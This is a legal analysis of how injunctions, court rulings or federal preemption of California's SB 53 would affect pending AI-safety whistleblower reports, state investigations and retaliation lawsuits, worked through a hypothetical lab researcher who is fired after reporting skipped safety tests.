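Section 1102.5 should be even safer from preemption because it regulates employment in every industry. But in *Ventress*, the Ninth Circuit barred a flight engineer's retaliation claim under this same California law, so a developer could cite that decision if Congress created a federal licensing system for AI models. The AI engineer who reported a false safety claim could answer that the jury would only have to compare the company's statement with its test results, not review the regulator's judgment.

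## What happens to reports and retaliation claims already under way

Suppose a safety researcher at a large developer in San Francisco calls the Attorney General's hotline on February 1, 2027, to report that an unreleased model gives expert-level help in making a pathogen and that the company has skipped tests its published framework promised. The Attorney General's office opens an investigation in March. The company fires the researcher on April 1 because of the call, and the researcher sues within days for lost pay and reinstatement. Then, on August 1, a court or Congress acts against state AI laws. In September, the company fires a colleague for having also called the hotline in February.

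No court has applied SB 53 to facts like these. In the table, "inference" marks the answers that also lack a close precedent.

| Event on August 1 | The report | The investigation | The researcher's lawsuit | The colleague fired in September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A temporary injunction stops the Attorney General from enforcing the transparency chapter | Stays on file | May have to pause under SB 53; can go on under other laws | Continues | Can sue |
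| A final ruling holds the transparency chapter unconstitutional | Stays on file (inference) | Ends under SB 53; can go on under other laws | Continues over the danger, and probably over the skipped tests (inference) | Same as the researcher (inference) |
| A federal statute bars only new state laws | Stays on file | Continues | Continues | Can sue |
| A federal statute bars states from enforcing existing AI laws | Stays on file (inference) | Probably ends under SB 53; can go on under other laws | Continues if the ban doesn't cover retaliation; otherwise depends on the wording (inference) | Can sue if the ban doesn't cover retaliation; otherwise probably cannot (inference) |

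### A temporary injunction

Such an injunction limits what the Attorney General may do to the developer. It does not require the office to return an employee's report, and the hotline stays open because an older law authorizes it.

The investigation is more vulnerable, and whether it can continue depends on the order's wording. Colorado's agreed order barred new investigations as well as lawsuits. Under similar terms, state lawyers could not investigate the skipped tests as a violation of SB 53. They could still investigate whether the company had misled the public about its testing, because consumer protection law covers that. A careful office would cite both laws when it opens the investigation.

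The researcher is not a party to the developer's federal case, so the researcher's state lawsuit continues. The developer might ask the Superior Court judge to pause it until the federal appeal ends. The judge may grant the request, but a pause would achieve little because the pathogen warning does not depend on the transparency chapter. The colleague's claim is equally good, since the injunction does not block the retaliation ban.

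### A final ruling against the transparency chapter

A final decision that the chapter violates the First Amendment would apply to past events as well as future ones. In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), the Supreme Court held that when it applies a rule of federal law to the parties before it, other courts must apply that rule in every case still open. If the Supreme Court struck down the chapter, the Attorney General could not collect a penalty for tests that a company skipped before the decision.

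A ruling that federal law preempts SB 53 would not reopen closed cases. In *Chicot County Drainage District v. Baxter State Bank* (1940), bondholders challenged a court-approved debt reduction after the Supreme Court had struck down the statute that authorized it. The Court held them to the earlier judgment and called the statute's existence before the ruling "an operative fact". A developer that had paid an SB 53 penalty under a final judgment would probably not get the money back.

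The ruling would not affect the researcher's claim over the pathogen warning. The claim over the warning about skipped tests is harder, because the duty behind that warning would turn out to have been invalid. But section 1107.1 requires only reasonable cause to believe that the company had violated the chapter, and that belief is most naturally judged as of the time the researcher acted on it. The chapter was in force in February, so a decision in August should not make the belief unreasonable in hindsight, though no court has ruled on this.

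People cannot always rely on a law that is later held invalid. In *Reynoldsville Casket Co. v. Hyde* (1995), Carol Hyde had sued a Pennsylvania company over a road accident after Ohio's normal deadline, relying on an Ohio statute that gave people more time to sue out-of-state defendants. After she filed, the Supreme Court held that statute unconstitutional in another case, and it then refused to let her suit continue. In *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1973), however, the Court let religious schools receive state money for services they had provided before it struck down the funding program.

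The researcher's position is closer to the schools' than to Hyde's. Hyde needed the invalid statute to stay in court, but the researcher sues under the whistleblower chapter and uses the transparency chapter only to explain a belief. If a court struck down the retaliation ban itself, the researcher would be in Hyde's position, and reliance probably would not save the SB 53 claim.

The same reasoning protects the colleague, who also called in February.

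### A federal ban on new state laws

A ban on new state laws would not apply to SB 53, so the report, the investigation and both employees' claims would continue.

If the Legislature corrects the drafting slip in section 1107.1(g) in 2028, a company could argue that the corrected section is a new law. Under section 9605 of California's Government Code, the parts of a section that an amendment leaves unchanged keep their original date. A court interpreting a federal statute would not have to follow that rule, but it would have little reason to treat a corrected word as a new retaliation law.

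### A federal ban on enforcing existing laws

The main federal proposals probably do not cover retaliation claims. If a court agreed, the researcher and the colleague could both continue. If it disagreed, the researcher's case would depend on whether the federal ban applies to a firing that happened before Congress acted.

Congress can end a pending lawsuit if it makes that intention clear. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 shields gun companies from most suits over crimes that other people commit with their products, and it required courts to dismiss pending suits of that kind. One followed a 1999 attack in Los Angeles, in which a gunman shot people at a Jewish community center and killed Joseph Ileto, a postal worker. Victims and relatives had sued gun companies under California's negligence and nuisance law, and members of Congress named the case as one they meant to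 stop.

In *Ileto v. Glock* (2009), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claims against Glock and another company. It held that a legal claim does not become a vested property right until the plaintiff has a final judgment that no court can review. Congress therefore needed only a rational reason to end the claims. Judge Marsha Berzon wrote separately to stress that the Due Process Clause still gives a pending claim some protection, because otherwise the court would not have needed to look for a rational reason.

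The gun law also ended claims based on statutes. In *District of Columbia v. Beretta* (2008), the District's highest local court applied the gun law to a pending suit under a local assault weapons statute. The court rejected the argument that Congress had taken the plaintiffs' property and owed them compensation. In its *Lawson v. Beretta USA Corp* brief opposing Supreme Court review of that decision, the Justice Department pointed out that lower courts had repeatedly rejected due process objections of this kind. The department was defending the statute, but *Ileto* supports its account.

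The Constitution would therefore do little to protect the researcher's lawsuit if Congress explicitly ordered courts to dismiss such cases. Congress cannot reopen a final judgment, but hardly any lawsuits filed in April reach one by August.

Congress could also distinguish between suits already filed and suits not yet filed. Another 2005 law, the Graves Amendment, protects car rental companies from certain suits over their customers' accidents. It applies to any suit filed after its enactment, even if the accident happened earlier. With that wording, the researcher's suit could continue, but someone the company fired on the same day who had not yet sued would lose the claim.

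### When Congress does not mention pending cases

Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives draft from June 2026 bars states from enforcing laws on AI development but does not mention pending claims or investigations. A court would have to decide whether the ban applied to them.

The federal rule comes from *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf left her job after a coworker sexually harassed her. While her appeal was pending, Congress allowed victims of intentional job discrimination to claim damages the law had not previously provided. The Supreme Court refused to apply the new provision to her case.

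Under *Landgraf*, a court first looks for an express instruction from Congress. If it finds none, it asks whether applying the new statute would impair rights a party had when it acted, increase liability for past conduct, or impose new duties on completed transactions. If so, the statute does not apply to those past events unless Congress clearly intended that result.

This presumption hurt Landgraf but would help the researcher, who had a right against retaliation on April 1. Using an August statute to cancel the researcher's claim would impair that right. The company would answer that a 2028 judgment would "enforce" SB 53 in 2028, so blocking it would apply the ban only to a future act. It could cite *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), in which the Fourth Circuit applied a new federal immunity for internet companies to messages users had posted before Congress created it. But Kenneth Zeran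 sued after the immunity took effect, and that statute said nobody could bring such a suit. The ban's word "enforce" is less explicit, and the researcher has already filed.

*Landgraf* would give less protection to claims for orders about the future. The Supreme Court there approved the reasoning in *American Steel Foundries v. Tri-City Central Trades Council* (1921), which applied a new labor statute to an existing injunction against picketing because an injunction governs future conduct. The researcher might therefore keep a claim for lost pay but lose the chance of reinstatement. At a salary of $300,000, the pay lost between April and August would be $100,000. An award for pay lost after August is harder to classify, though it would still compensate for the April firing.

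### California's harsher rule on repeal

Under *California Government Code § 9606* (1943), the Legislature may repeal any statute at any time unless doing so would impair vested rights, and people who act under a statute do so knowing this.

Under *Governing Board v. Mann* (1977), repealing a statute ends every pending action that rests solely on it, even after a trial judgment, unless the Legislature included a clause preserving the action. A school district had won a trial court judgment allowing it to dismiss Thomas Mann, a tenured teacher, over a marijuana conviction. While he appealed, the Legislature barred public agencies from penalizing people for old convictions like his, and the California Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment.

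The rule helped an employee in that case, but it also applies to claims that employees bring. In *South Coast Regional Com. v. Gordon* (1978), the California Court of Appeal confirmed that the rule covers civil penalties and other remedies that do not come from the common law. The court listed three exceptions: a savings clause, a vested right, and a new statute that simultaneously reenacts the old one in substantially the same form. If the California Legislature itself repealed SB 53 without a savings clause, the researcher's SB 53 claim would almost certainly end. A common-law claim for wrongful dismissal would not depend on the repealed statute.

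A California appeals court has treated federal preemption of a state statute like a repeal, although a federal statute does not repeal a California one. In *Rankin v. Longs Drug Stores California, Inc.* (2009), Adam Rankin brought a class action against a pharmacy chain because its job application asked about drug convictions in the previous seven years. The California Labor Code prohibited part of that question, and nearly 78,000 people received notice of the suit. Shortly before the trial, Congress passed a law allowing pharmacies to ask applicants about drug crimes "notwithstanding State law". Rankin argued that the new law could not excuse questions the company had asked earlier.

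Justice McDonald held that Congress had in effect partly repealed the California right without a savings clause, so Rankin's pending suit had to end. He relied on *Hamm v. Rock Hill* (1964), in which the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the trespass convictions of civil rights protesters who had sat at segregated lunch counters. Congress had since given people a right to be served there, and punishing the protesters would no longer have served a purpose. Rankin pointed out that Congress had delayed the pharmacy provision's start by about six months. The court did not accept the delay as a substitute for a savings clause, so a federal AI law with a delayed start would not necessarily protect existing claims either.

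*Rankin* is the company's best precedent, and a San Francisco trial judge would have to take it seriously. But the researcher has several good answers. Whether a federal statute applies to past events is a question of federal law, so the judge should begin with *Landgraf*. The pharmacy law also gave employers a right to do exactly what Rankin had sued over. None of the main AI proposals gives developers a right to fire whistleblowers, and section 113 of the June draft would prohibit such firings. Congress would still condemn retaliation, so the reason for excusing past offenders would not apply.

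If the federal statute does not mention pending claims, the researcher should therefore win the claim for lost pay. This is an inference, however, and there is a real risk of losing. That risk would be greater under a moratorium with no whistleblower protections of its own.

The researcher could lose the state claim without gaining a federal one. Section 113 would create a new liability for employers, so under *Landgraf* it probably would not apply to an April firing unless Congress clearly made it retroactive.

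The Attorney General would be in a weaker position than the researcher. In *Landgraf*, the Supreme Court noted the old common-law rule that officials cannot punish past acts once a legislature repeals the penalty. A state suing for penalties also has no personal loss to recover. The SB 53 part of the investigation would probably end, although the office could argue that Congress had replaced the company's duties with similar federal ones.

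### The colleague and the three-year limit

If the federal ban covers retaliation claims, the colleague has the hardest case. The company fires the colleague in September, after the ban takes effect, so applying the ban would not obviously be retroactive.

The colleague could argue that the past event was the call to the hotline. In *INS v. St. Cyr* (2001), the Supreme Court considered immigrants who had pleaded guilty when the law still let them ask a judge not to deport them. Congress later abolished that relief. The Court held that these immigrants could still ask for it, partly because they had probably relied on it when they pleaded. The colleague also took an irreversible step while the law protected whistleblowers. The argument is respectable, but *St. Cyr* concerned what the government could do to the immigrants, while SB 53 regulates a private employer's later decision. A company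 that expected a federal ban would have an incentive to delay retaliating until the ban took effect.

Section 113 of the June draft might give the colleague the missing protection, because the firing would come after enactment. But the section mainly protects reports of federal violations, and the colleague's February call was about a danger and a state violation.

The federal ban in the June draft would expire after three years, and SB 53 would then become enforceable again, so a judge could pause the researcher's suit instead of dismissing it. A repealed statute, by contrast, generally does not come back into force when the Legislature repeals the law that removed it (*California Government Code § 9607*). Section 356 of the Code of Civil Procedure might protect a colleague who had not yet filed, because it pauses the filing deadline while a "statutory prohibition" prevents a suit. No known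 decision applies it to a federal ban of this kind. A company would argue that the September firing was lawful under the rules then in force, and that the ban's expiry could not make it unlawful afterward.

### Whether old confidentiality agreements become enforceable again

Most of these events do not affect SB 53's ban on gag contracts. If a federal statute displaced that ban too, the company might sue the researcher for breaking a confidentiality agreement in February.

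*Landgraf* gives the researcher a strong defense. In February, SB 53 barred the company from enforcing the agreement against a protected call, so the researcher broke no enforceable promise. Reviving the agreement for that call would create liability for a completed act, which the presumption against retroactivity is meant to prevent. This defense should hold even if the researcher signed the agreement in 2024, before SB 53 existed, but no court has ruled on the question.

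A court is unlikely to hold the gag ban itself unconstitutional, but if one did, the researcher would be less secure. The company could argue under *Harper* that the ban had never validly limited its contract. The researcher would then depend on older protections, including the federal trade secret immunity and courts' reluctance to enforce contracts that hide lawbreaking. Section 47 of the California Civil Code also creates a privilege that blocks many lawsuits over statements made to persuade an agency to act, though courts apply it less readily to contract claims.

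A court would, however, judge new disclosures under the law in force when they are made. If investigators asked the researcher for more test results in October, after a federal statute had displaced the gag ban, a court might order the researcher not to disclose anything further. It would be safer for the researcher to wait for a subpoena and speak through a lawyer. Section 1102.5 would also help, because it stops employers from adopting rules against giving information to a public body's investigation when the employee reasonably suspects a violation of law.

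### What the state may do with its files

None of the four events would automatically require California to destroy or return what it has received. The researcher volunteered the February report, so the company has no obvious right to get it back. The Attorney General should also preserve it because it is evidence in the retaliation suit.

Reports that the company had to send to the Office of Emergency Services are more open to challenge. If a court found that SB 53 had unconstitutionally compelled them, the company could ask for them back. In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court recognized that a judge can order the government to return or destroy records it should not have obtained. The company could also question how well California protects confidential records. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court noted that the Attorney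 General's office had mistakenly posted nearly 2,000 confidential charity forms on its website.

California would answer that it collected the reports in good faith under a law then in force. In *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use evidence that police had found under an inspection statute, even though a court struck down the statute the day after the search. *Krull* concerned searches, not compelled speech, but courts are usually even less willing to exclude evidence from civil cases. This suggests that the state could probably use both kinds of report as leads in a consumer protection or public nuisance investigation. The office's legal position would be strongest if it used the researcher's voluntary report to decide what to subpoena under its older powers, then built the case on the subpoenaed documents.

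A federal ban on enforcing AI development laws would not obviously stop California from reading the SB 53 files it already has, because reading a file does not enforce the law. The June draft expressly lets states keep laws on handling information they receive under the federal act. That exception would not cover older SB 53 files, so California would have to rely on the ban's limited scope.

### Public access and the annual summaries

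The exemption from public records requests is in section 22757.13(f), part of the transparency chapter. An injunction against enforcing the company duties would leave the exemption in place. A final ruling limited to those duties should too, because the exemption compels no speech and protects the developer as well as the employee. A federal ban on regulating AI development should not displace it either, because it only governs what state agencies may withhold.

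If a court nevertheless struck down the whole chapter, the state would probably lose the exemption even for reports it had already received, because a record can usually be withheld under the Public Records Act only if it is exempt when someone requests it. The older exemption for complaints, in section 7923.600 of the Government Code, should still cover the researcher's call. That exemption also applies to the Office of Emergency Services, but a company's incident report is less clearly a complaint, and a routine summary of internal-use risk is not one. To withhold those, the state would have to rely on exemptions for trade secrets or security procedures, or show that secrecy clearly served the public interest better than disclosure.

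Copies of reports that California had sent to the federal government would fall under the Freedom of Information Act. The June draft exempts the new federal audit reports from that act but does not mention reports from California. To withhold the California reports, federal officials would have to use the act's existing exemptions for confidential sources and trade secrets.

The transparency chapter also requires the annual summaries, but this duty falls on state officials and imposes nothing on developers, so the summaries should continue after an injunction or a federal ban. The researcher's call would count toward the Attorney General's summary for the period in which the office reviewed it, even if the company had since won its case. The Office of Emergency Services' summary would shrink if developers no longer had to report incidents.

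If the whole chapter were preempted, officials would no longer have to publish either summary, though they could still choose to. SB 53's instruction to leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality would no longer bind them. With only a few reports in a year, even a bare description of the danger might let a company work out who had reported it.

### A savings clause for pending matters

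Congress could settle most of these questions with a short addition to any preemption provision:

> This section does not affect any claim, investigation or penalty arising from conduct before its effective date, whether or not anyone has filed suit. A person who made a disclosure that state law protected at the time keeps that protection against later retaliation and against any contract claim over the disclosure. A state may keep, protect and use information it received before the effective date.

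The first sentence of the savings clause would let the researcher and the Attorney General finish their cases. The second would protect the colleague, whom a clause limited to past conduct would not cover, and would stop the company from reviving its confidentiality agreement. The third would settle who controls the files. No savings clause could preserve a duty that violates the First Amendment, so this one would not help after a final ruling against the transparency chapter.

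Section 121 of the June draft contains no clause preserving pending cases. The exceptions in the sponsors' summary of the July FRONTIER Act preserve state law on certain subjects, but not pending cases. It is unconfirmed whether the FRONTIER Act's November revision, the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act has such a clause. The question is less urgent for these three because they leave stronger state laws in place.

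Congress sometimes deliberately leaves pending cases out of a law. A 1990 civil rights bill would have applied in part to cases already in court, but President George H. W. Bush vetoed it. The 1991 act that Landgraf relied on omitted that language. When the Supreme Court decided Landgraf's case in 1994, it concluded that legislators had probably agreed to leave the question unresolved.

If California repealed SB 53 to make way for a federal system, it would need its own savings clause. Otherwise the repeal could end retaliation claims that had survived preemption. In *Daghlian v. DeVry University, Inc.*, a student conceded that he had lost his claims under a California law on private colleges because the state had let it lapse without a savings clause. The Legislature did adopt a clause, *California Education Code § 94809.6*, that preserves certain suits already filed under that law, whether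 or not they had reached a final judgment. A clause for SB 53 should also cover employees who have reported a danger but not yet faced retaliation.
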